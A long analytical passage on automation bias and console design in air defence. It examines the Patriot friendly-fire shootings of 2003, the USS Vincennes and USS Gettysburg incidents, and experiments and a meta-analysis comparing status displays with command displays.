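Of about 13 ballistic missile labels, about 4 would be false. An operator who knew only that the machine detected 99% of missiles and was wrong about one aircraft in 10,000 would probably expect far fewer. Because the number of sorties is so large, the result depends heavily on the second rate:

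| Share of sorties mislabelled (illustrative) | False labels | Correct labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 82% |

Detecting every missile instead of 99% of them would barely change the last column, but a different mix of traffic would change it greatly. With 500 incoming missiles and 500 friendly sorties, the rates in the middle row would produce about 495 correct labels and a 5% chance of one false label. Launching automatically on the label makes much more sense in such a war than in Iraq. A confidence cue that ignored the amount of friendly traffic would show the same figure in both wars.

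Sorties are also a crude unit, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot radar while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, and one error in 10,000 observations would mean 100 false labels per million. Riggs's report of hundreds of false missile tracks is closer to this than to the four in the example, though some of his tracks may have come from interference. The number of real missiles is uncertain too. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. If the computer labelled those as well, the false share in the example would fall from 32% to about 22%.

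Hawley reports that 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were of friendly aircraft. This counts only launches, so it leaves out every false label that a crew rejected and cannot confirm or refute the example. He describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so only 1 of the 10 engagements under the ballistic missile label was of a friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 3 friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes a US F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft.

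The same arithmetic applies to the second battery's report. In the example, if another battery checked each of the 13 labels and made independent errors, almost no false labels would remain. But if whatever caused the first radar's error also caused the same error in its neighbour four times out of five, about 27% of the labels reported by both batteries would still be false. A symbol showing that several batteries are tracking an object is good evidence only if their errors do not share a cause, and interference between neighbouring radars is a shared cause.

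### Displays, training and the Army's way of buying equipment

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, a problem seen in earlier exercises, and Patriot batteries had too little information from other air-defence systems. The third was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software", which the Board thought poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It explained that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The public summary does not identify any particular fault in the displays.

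Hawley also wants soldiers to make the final decision, but he doubts that giving them more control is enough. He thinks the people and organisations may be harder to fix than the technology. Operators of an automatic system spend long periods with nothing unusual to do, then have a minute or so to understand a situation and intervene. Hawley says people are very poor at this, and that the Army made it harder with short training, rote drills and personnel practices that moved soldiers on before they became proficient. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Such a crew would approve whatever the console proposed in approval mode and fail to stop it in automatic mode, so switching between them would change little. Later experiments in simulated strike and drone control compare the two modes directly.

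If training is harder to change than consoles, that is a reason to build consoles that depend on it less. Even if the tactical director had learned in a classroom what "ready" did in automatic mode, he would still have had to remember it under extreme pressure. He would not have needed to if the design had separated readying from firing. Hawley partly answers this argument in his 2007 review, where he notes that the Army had assumed operators would make up for the computer's known classification errors but had never tested whether they could. A new console built on the same untested assumption could fail in the same way.

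*Machine Failing* traces the cause further back, to how the Army and Raytheon developed the software. Under their step-by-step process, soldiers tried the system only when the design was nearly finished and changes were expensive. Hawley told its author that one early Patriot interface was so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because of the money already spent. This helps explain how a poor display can stay in use after people have noticed its faults.

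### What changed after 2003

The first change after the F/A-18 was lost was to engagement authority. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred crews from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Patriot crews launched no more missiles in the campaign and had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence was never tested. In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority over Patriot.

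An Army briefing on lessons from the war recommended that crews operate such systems manually rather than on automatic, and that the Army avoid leaving batteries to fight on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The briefing found that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. That would have left them less able to notice that a missile track was in the same part of the sky as a returning jet.

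The Army then revised some of the software as Post-Deployment Build 6 and tested it in 2006 together with a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. Hawley compares this centre to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a larger team builds up a picture of the air battle. The centre was meant to take over firing decisions from the two operators in a battery's van if tests showed that it made those decisions more accurate without slowing them too much. The change addresses the isolation that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but it is less obviously a remedy for the F/A-18 shooting, in which the mistaken order came from the battalion command post.

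The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release it still contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly left out the human performance problems. He was more hopeful about training that stressed active thinking over drills, and about a planned integrated battle command system for air and missile defence.

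Ten years later, Hawley's assessment was mixed. He thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had added oversight of engagement decisions, and training now included incidents like those of 2003. Instructors taught operators to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, a check that nobody at Echo had time to make. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still left their posts too soon to become expert. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He saw the same weaknesses in the development of Patriot's successors.

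Hawley's 2017 list of changes does not include a confidence cue. An operator trained as he describes can ask for more data about a doubtful track, but must first have a reason to doubt it. The closest thing to a confidence cue in the public accounts of Patriot is still the symbol Riggs's sources described, which showed Echo's crew that other batteries were also tracking the missile.

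## Misidentified tracks on Aegis ships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on its way to Dubai, and killed the roughly 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor had supplied the wrong label while the ship's computer held data suggesting otherwise, whereas in both Patriot shootings of 2003 the wrong label came from a computer.

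The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a combat system that joins a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The main evidence about what its crew saw comes from a military inquiry led by Rear Admiral Fogarty. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's computer recordings with the crew's testimony. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments that disagree on important points. The recordings include most operators' button presses but not those of the captain and his two closest advisers, so nobody knows what those three had called up on their consoles.

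### How an airliner became an F-14

The Vincennes's radar detected the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor looked at a list of airline flights, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there.

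Airliners reply to IFF signals in Mode 3, which military aircraft can also use, while only military aircraft use Mode 2. Flight 655 sent a Mode 3 code throughout its flight, and the ship's main computer recorded no other reply from it. But the supervisor also had a separate box that showed IFF replies from one patch of sky at a time. When he selected the airliner on his console, the box began accepting replies from the area around the airliner, but that area did not move with the aircraft. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, so the box was still accepting replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on.

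The box then showed a Mode 2 code, 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thinks it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the atmosphere that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor attributed the code to the track that was actually the airliner. According to the investigation's timeline, he announced a "possible F-14" over the ship's voice circuits, but Crist quotes him as saying more firmly that the track "breaks as F-14". Another sailor tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

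A tag on those screens could hold 24 characters, enough for a note such as "POSS F-14, 1 IFF REPLY" (invented wording), but the investigation records only "F-14". The tag resembled a label a computer might have attached, and it did not show the identification's source, age or strength. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on air tracks to the captain's team, sent the aircraft another IFF query and got only a Mode 3 reply. This did not disprove the label, since an F-14 could also answer in Mode 3.

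The label then spread by voice and radio. The Vincennes reported an approaching F-14 to the task force commander in Bahrain, who had no live data link to check it with. The crew addressed some warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would have thought meant his own plane. About a minute after the tag appeared on the large screen, an officer jumped up and told the captain, once, that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement.

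### Altitude as a number

The large screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. To find that, an operator had to select the track and read a small text panel on his own console, which also listed about ten other items, including course, speed, range, bearing and IFF replies. The panel showed only the current altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to compare it with an earlier figure from memory.

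Flight 655 kept climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. The reports reaching the captain were correct until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, when the coordinator began to report over the voice circuit that it was descending. According to Crowe, the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

Fogarty could not determine why the coordinator reported a descent. One suggestion was that the coordinator confused range with altitude on his panel, or read out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude. The recorded figures make this plausible. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles nearly matched its altitude in thousands of feet. After that, the range fell as the altitude rose. Someone who read the range as thousands of feet would report a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist says the coordinator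 reported.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Distance misread as thousands of feet | What the coordinator recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 feet | 15,000 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | 12,000 feet | No change since 15 miles |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet | 10,000 feet and falling |

This does not explain why three other crew members supported the report of a descent, or why several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, and Fogarty thinks at least one operator was remembering that reading.

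Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. A few minutes after the first report, 4474 referred to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, and one operator selected that track for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have called up the old number by mistake. The other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, however, so a glance at its data would not by itself have suggested a dive to 7,800 feet.

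A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigation proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort what they see to fit that belief. Conditions on the Vincennes encouraged this. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the consoles. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the track as a possible threat. He kept his own console on the boats and relied on his air-warfare adviser for the aircraft. The adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the panel in front of him, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

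The word "ascending" would have been harder to misread than two similar numbers, and people who had not selected the track could have seen a trend on the large screen. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into such a display, along with a better way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and the Navy later funded research into decision aids for such crews. A trend display would have allowed the captain to notice the error without asking anyone. It might not have changed the coordinator's reports, since his own display already showed the altitude rising.

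One of the large screens also showed the airway as a single line, without its width of 20 nautical miles. The aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but the captain thought this suspicious because the airliners he had seen flew along the middle.

### Did the F-14 label matter?

Crowe thought the label had made little difference. Without it, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would still have had a duty to defend his ship. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was flying towards the Vincennes during a gunfight and did not answer warnings. An attacker might also have used a civilian IFF code to disguise itself.

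His argument treats the errors separately, but they may have been connected. If the F-14 label led the coordinator to see a descent, removing the label would also have removed that error, and Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The label also made missing evidence less informative. The captain held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no F-14 radar signal from the aircraft. But F-14s can fly with their radars off, and the captain later cited this as one reason he thought the lack of a signal proved little. The anti-radiation missile label similarly made the Tornado's missing IFF reply less informative in 2003.

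The crew of USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also heard the track reported as an F-14, but their captain judged that it was no threat. It would not pass close enough to his ship, F-14s were not known for attacking ships, and it was emitting no radar signals. Some of his crew read its civilian IFF code and thought it was an airliner. The same label therefore did not lead both captains to fire, but the Sides was not in a gunfight or on the aircraft's course.

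The crew of the Vincennes did not rely too much on their main computer, and Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Automation bias fits only the first step, when the supervisor accepted a reading from his IFF box without checking where it came from, because after that the crew trusted one another.

### Who labelled the F/A-18s

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, were attacking the carrier's strike group with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile brought down one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released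 in December 2025, the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times.

The public accounts agree that the Gettysburg treated the first jet as a cruise missile, but they do not establish whether a person or the software applied that label. Marine Corps Times reports that the two jets fired on were first tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly". The Washington Times (2025) also says they appeared on the operators' screens as unknown contacts, but neither report explains how the classification changed from unknown to missile.

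Either an operator or the software could have misidentified the jets. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Aegis operators can assign an identity by hand or let the computer assign one from a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply. If the computer labelled the jets, the case resembles the loss of the Tornado, but if an operator did, it is closer to the Vincennes.

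The fullest account of the mistake, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, is less reliable. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it some nine months before the investigation came out and does not name his sources. He says that a Gettysburg operator received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the ship switched off part of its radar so that its helicopter could land safely. According to Eyer, the jet was "mistakenly identified" as a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile, when the radar found it again, but he does not say by whom.

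TWZ confirms that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. If Eyer is right about the rest, the ship lost the jet's identity along with its track. When the radar loses an object and finds it again, the new track may not carry the old identity. A console could show that a new track began where a friendly one had just disappeared, but none of the accounts mentions such a cue.

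### How the IFF and data-link faults looked

The Gettysburg's crew could recognise a friendly jet electronically either through IFF, including the encrypted Mode 5, or through Link 16, a data link over which friendly aircraft report their position and identity. Both had been failing for weeks. The investigators' list of IFF faults, quoted by TWZ, included out-of-date replies on the screens, missing Mode 5 symbols and replies that the computer did not match with data from the ships' shared radar network. Link 16 had also been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

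A missing Mode 5 symbol looks the same on an operator's screen whether the aircraft is hostile or the ship's equipment is faulty. Out-of-date replies are even harder to interpret because they make the system appear to be working. The crew on watch did not know that the IFF had failed, and The Washington Times reports that a shift change had just brought in operators who had not been told about the fault. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The 1987 Patriot console, by contrast, gave an operator at battalion a separate alert when an IFF exchange did not finish.

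Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the ship also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who believed that and knew missiles were on the way could easily have taken an unknown track approaching the carrier for a missile. The strike group had changed its plans that night and reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. A display listing the friendly aircraft still in the air would have contradicted the crew's belief, but only if the display had received that information.

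Eyer adds that an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and apparently pressed a button to report it, but that the message got stuck in the computer. He blames known faults in software that the Navy had delivered to the ship without telling the crew about them. These claims are not established findings, but if they are true, the Gettysburg's problem was nearly the opposite of the Vincennes's, where spoken reports overrode correct data in the computer.

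### Blue tracks

The friendly label appeared too late. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, on what the Gettysburg had identified as a cruise missile. Marine Corps Times puts the two launches at 11:25 to 11:26, so at least one person could see the blue tracks as the missiles were being fired. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times does not say which screen the officer was looking at, and the Gettysburg's own consoles may not have shown the same thing.

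The strike group's battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire for almost five minutes. Eyer reports that people on the carrier had known all along that the jet was friendly, and that one of them said so on the air-defence circuit without getting through. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Changing a symbol's colour on one display does not necessarily alert someone at another display who is about to fire at the same object. An alert that two ships have identified a track differently might get that person's attention. Patriot's battalion software raised an alert of this kind in 1987, but such an alert would depend on the data links that were failing that night.

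The Navy concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. It found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. TWZ also quotes a finding that the decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", which the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The captain left the ship a month later, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents the handover as ordinary.

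Fogarty found that the Vincennes's captain acted prudently on the information he used. The Gettysburg's captain was judged more strictly, on all the information available to him. By that standard, the rising altitude and civilian IFF code in the Vincennes's computer would also have counted against its captain. The standard is fair if a person could have found the evidence in time, which depends partly on the console's design.

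### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues argue that Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things but differ in how the Army and the Navy use them. Aegis, like Patriot, can identify tracks and fire without an operator's approval. Kahn and colleagues point to the rote drills that Hawley criticised and to Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic mode the default for Patriot crews. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when the computer could do it, and Navy training warns that the equipment may be wrong. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

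This fits much of the record, since the Vincennes's crew relied more on one another's reports than on their consoles. But Kahn and colleagues go too far in saying that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this. The computer had the aircraft's altitude and Mode 3 code, but Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The only identity in the system was the one the crew had entered, so they did not overrule a correct machine label.

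A 1991 training manual, which they cite as an example of the Navy's caution, tells crews that IFF equipment may be faulty and that they should get friendly aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. But it also says that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Eyer describes a similar rule in the Red Sea, where ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. The Navy's rule can therefore lead crews to fire on unknown aircraft, which Patriot's "weapons tight" status protected. This makes it especially important for an Aegis console to show whether an aircraft isn't replying or the receiver isn't working.

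A larger team, like the one in Patriot's new Fire Coordination Center, is not a complete safeguard either. Four of the Vincennes's crew reported or supported the mistaken claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. People listening to the same voice circuit and looking at the same tag can make the same mistake, just as two Patriot radars with a shared fault can.

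The comparison also relies on a few shootings from different decades and kinds of war. Reports disagree on whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery shot down three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, so that incident is not yet evidence about how consoles affect operators' decisions.

The Navy mainly emphasised organisational problems in the Gettysburg case. In a statement quoted by Janes, it said that too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group contributed to the shooting. The cruiser had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Better backup would have helped, since several people apparently had evidence that the jet was friendly but did not push others to act on it.

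Some faults would mislead even a well-trained crew. Doctrine could not have made the Vincennes's IFF box follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into a mode in which it would. On the Gettysburg, training could have taught operators to ask whether the IFF was working, but they needed a reason to ask. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other types of ship, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shooting.

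## Experiments comparing status displays with command displays

Each crew in the Patriot and Aegis shootings saw only one version of its screen, so we cannot tell from the records what a different message would have changed. Experimenters can keep the evidence and the time limit the same and vary only the message. Much of the case for status displays comes from two small experiments of this kind. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared ways of helping people identify aircraft, and in 2001 Sarter and Schroeder compared ways of warning pilots about ice.

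### Aircraft identification with four kinds of help

Crocoll and Coury asked 32 people to identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group worked without an aid, a second saw status information about the target, a third saw a recommendation, and a fourth saw both. The aid was sometimes wrong, so the experimenters could look at good and bad advice separately.

In this task, people who had the aid did better than people without it when the aid was right, and it made little difference whether the aid gave a recommendation or only status information. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least in the group that saw only status information.

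The group that saw both status information and recommendations matters most to a console designer, because showing both is the natural compromise. This group coped less well with wrong advice than the group that saw only status information, which suggests that status information protects people less when a recommendation appears beside it. People may read the recommendation first and then stop reading.

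### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall during its approach to land. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps. They practise wing-stall recovery throughout their training but rarely encounter tailplane stalls, and a pilot who mistakes one for the other may make things worse.

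Sarter and Schroeder tested part of a "smart icing system", a computer aid then under development. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the wider project, cite two American airline accidents of the 1990s as the reason for it. The planned system would have run the ice protection automatically, kept the aircraft within safe limits, adapted the flight controls in severe icing and coordinated all this with the crew. Sarter and Schroeder studied only the messages to the crew. They compared a status display, which described the icing, with a command display, which told pilots what to do about it.

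The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, one with no aid, one with a status display and one with a command display. Every pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, or 180 per group. Between approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing, but pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

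The most important result is that pilots given wrong advice did worse than pilots without an aid. If they had ignored messages that didn't fit what they saw and felt, the two groups would have done about equally well. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some judgements that the pilots would otherwise have made correctly. This happened with status displays too, so a status display reduces the harm from a wrong diagnosis but doesn't remove it.

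The effect of familiarity is also plausible, because pilots who haven't met a condition before have less to compare the message with and must take more on trust. In air defence, the closest equivalent would be a wrong label for a rare object such as an anti-radiation missile, because few operators have seen a real one approach.

### Why a command is harder to check

The usual explanation is that a command lets people skip the diagnosis. Suppose a pilot extends the flaps and feels the control column shake, which suggests ice on the tail. A status display that reads "ICE ON WING" (invented wording) contradicts this directly, while a command display that reads "NOSE DOWN, ADD POWER" contradicts it only by implication. To notice the conflict, the pilot has to work out that these actions suit ice on the wing and remember that the symptoms pointed to the tail. The cockpit display researchers Andre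 and Wickens described this as reasoning backwards, from the response to the situation that would justify it.

An operator may not be able to work backwards from a recommended action to the situation behind it, because several situations can call for the same action. "ENGAGE 417?" could follow from a hostile aircraft, an anti-radiation missile or a ballistic missile, and the evidence against each is different. A slow speed, for example, is strong evidence against a ballistic missile but very weak evidence against a hostile aircraft. An operator who doesn't know which of the three the computer has identified cannot know which figure to check.

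This explanation fits the results, but a worse outcome with commands doesn't prove it, because people might consult the contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway. An experiment with naval officers trained in air warfare points to something in between. The officers saw a map of the airspace, detailed data about one aircraft and a set of possible responses. The researchers varied the set, and the officers tended to order whatever it offered. Their separate ratings of the threat did not change with the set, so they had assessed the aircraft in much the same way but acted differently. Very experienced officers were just as susceptible as less experienced ones. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning, against their own later judgement, behaved similarly.

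If operators can judge correctly and still follow a wrong recommendation, making the evidence easier to find will prevent only some of the errors. Designers might also need to have operators give their own assessment before seeing the recommendation, which takes time.

The distinction between status and command is also weaker in air defence than in a cockpit. Researchers analysed how command-level Navy officers made decisions and found that 94% of the officers' choices of action came from recognising a tactic that the rules of engagement prescribed. An officer who decides this way needs only the label, because the rules specify the action. The missile symbol in the Tornado case was a status display, but under the self-defence rules it worked much like a proposal to fire. Replacing a command with a label would do little to help such a crew unless the label also prompted them to check the track's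 speed and height.

### Small groups, frequent errors and saved seconds

Both experiments were small. With nine pilots per group, as in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, a standard two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. With eight people per group, as there would be if Crocoll and Coury's participants were split evenly, the figure is about 1.5. Each of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots flew 20 approaches, which made the individual averages steadier but could not compensate for a group that happened to include two or three unusually good pilots. Small experiments can miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the size of the differences they find, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size.

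The aids were also wrong more often than most fielded systems, which would have been hard to avoid. One wrong message in 20 approaches is already an error rate of 5%. Testing a wrong message in both familiar and unfamiliar ice, with the autopilot on and off, takes at least four, or 20%. People would probably trust a more reliable aid more, so the experiments may understate how readily operators follow a rare mistake. They may also overstate how many mistakes an operator would face in a year of work.

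Another objection is that commands save time. A pilot close to the ground, or an operator with 20 seconds left to launch, may not be able to turn a description into an action quickly enough. This is why resolution advisories in airliners are commands.

How much these objections matter depends on the aid's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of messages that are right. Let *g* be the extra successes that a command display brings over a status display when the message is right, and *c* the extra failures when it is wrong. The command display does better overall if

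*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *c*, or equivalently *r* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

Invented numbers can illustrate the pattern that Sarter and Schroeder reported. Suppose that people handle 70% of cases correctly without an aid. When the aid's message is right, they handle 85% correctly with a status display and 90% with a command display. When it is wrong, they handle 60% correctly with a status display and 40% with a command display.

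| Share of messages that are right | No aid | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 72.5% | 65% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 70% | 83.8% | 87.5% |

Here the command display does 5 points better than the status display when its message is right and 20 points worse when it is wrong, so it gives better average results once more than 80% of its messages are right. If a failure after a wrong message is five times as serious as a failure after a right one, the threshold rises to about 95%. Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is therefore stricter than the best average result requires. It makes more sense if a wrong action kills people and a slow one usually doesn't.

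The share of messages that are correct depends on the traffic as well as the software. In the illustration for Iraq, where 32% of ballistic missile labels are false, the status display would score higher on the table's measure, 77% to 74%. In the imagined war with equal numbers of missiles and friendly flights, the command display would score higher. The laboratory's high error rates may therefore be realistic for a battery with many friendly aircraft overhead and few missiles.

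### Whether failures cost more once the machine chooses the action

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, or if it reached a later stage. By this definition, a command display is more automated than a status display, because it automates the choice of action as well as the analysis.

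The original publications rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no relation.

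Crocoll and Coury's experiment shows how it works. Four conditions make six pairs. If the unaided group does worst and the three aided groups tie, then three pairs agree with the order of automation and three are ties. With the standard correction for ties,

tau = 3 / √(6 × 3) ≈ 0.71

Onnasch and colleagues give that experiment this value, which fits the finding that the three aids were about equally useful when they were right. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment has a value of 1, so the command display was better than the status display when the advice was accurate.

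The averages across the experiments were as follows. Situation awareness means a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and around it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
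| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helped when it worked, but hurt when it broke down and people had to take over. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and the harm after a breakdown would then no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

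Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, including the two described above. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine begins to choose the action. People who choose actions themselves stay familiar enough with the situation to take over.

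This finding is the one most often relevant to console design, but it rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's experiment had a tau of −1 and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's had −0.82, which average to the −0.90 in the result. Both experiments came from the same research group, and two of its members were among the four people who carried out the meta-analysis. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Sarter and Schroeder contributed only to the average for routine performance.

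A breakdown is also different from a wrong recommendation. After a breakdown, the person has to do the task by hand, perhaps after losing practice, whereas an aid that gives a wrong recommendation still seems to be working, and the person has to notice that it isn't. The crews in the Patriot shootings faced the second problem. Onnasch and colleagues counted acting on wrong advice only as one sign of poor situation awareness. Three of the six experiments reported on situation awareness, and only the one by Manzey and colleagues found that it got worse with more automation.

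The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. It neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that a wrong command does more harm than a wrong label, for which the main evidence is still the individual experiments. Onnasch and colleagues were cautious about the small number of studies. They found no relation between display design and the results, but did not conclude from this that good displays don't help.

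### Later experiments and the argument over them

Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the stage of automation in a simulated robotic arm task, in routine conditions and when something unexpected happened. Onnasch and colleagues included the experiment in their table before it was published, and its results were among the clearest there. In every comparison, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness. These results support the general trade-off well, but operators have more time to think when controlling a robotic arm than when responding to an incoming missile.

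*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is closer to the military case. A computer found and identified a target, and the pilot either kept control of weapon release or left that to the computer as well. Pilots made more tracking errors when flying manually than with either form of automation. They responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept control of the weapon than under full automation. The experimenters took this as a performance reason, separate from any moral one, to leave weapon release to pilots. The result concerns pilots' alertness and doesn't show whether they would have refused to fire at a target that the computer had misidentified.

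Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about stage models extend to experiments of this kind. They argue that complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts, so they want researchers to derive design principles from evidence gathered in complex systems. Their own experiments with licensed operators in nuclear control-room simulators, published in 2020, did not produce the expected trade-off. Their concern about the evidence is reasonable, because 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues used students, and only three used experts in a realistic simulation. Onnasch and colleagues found that this did not affect the results, but with only three expert studies they were unlikely to detect an effect.

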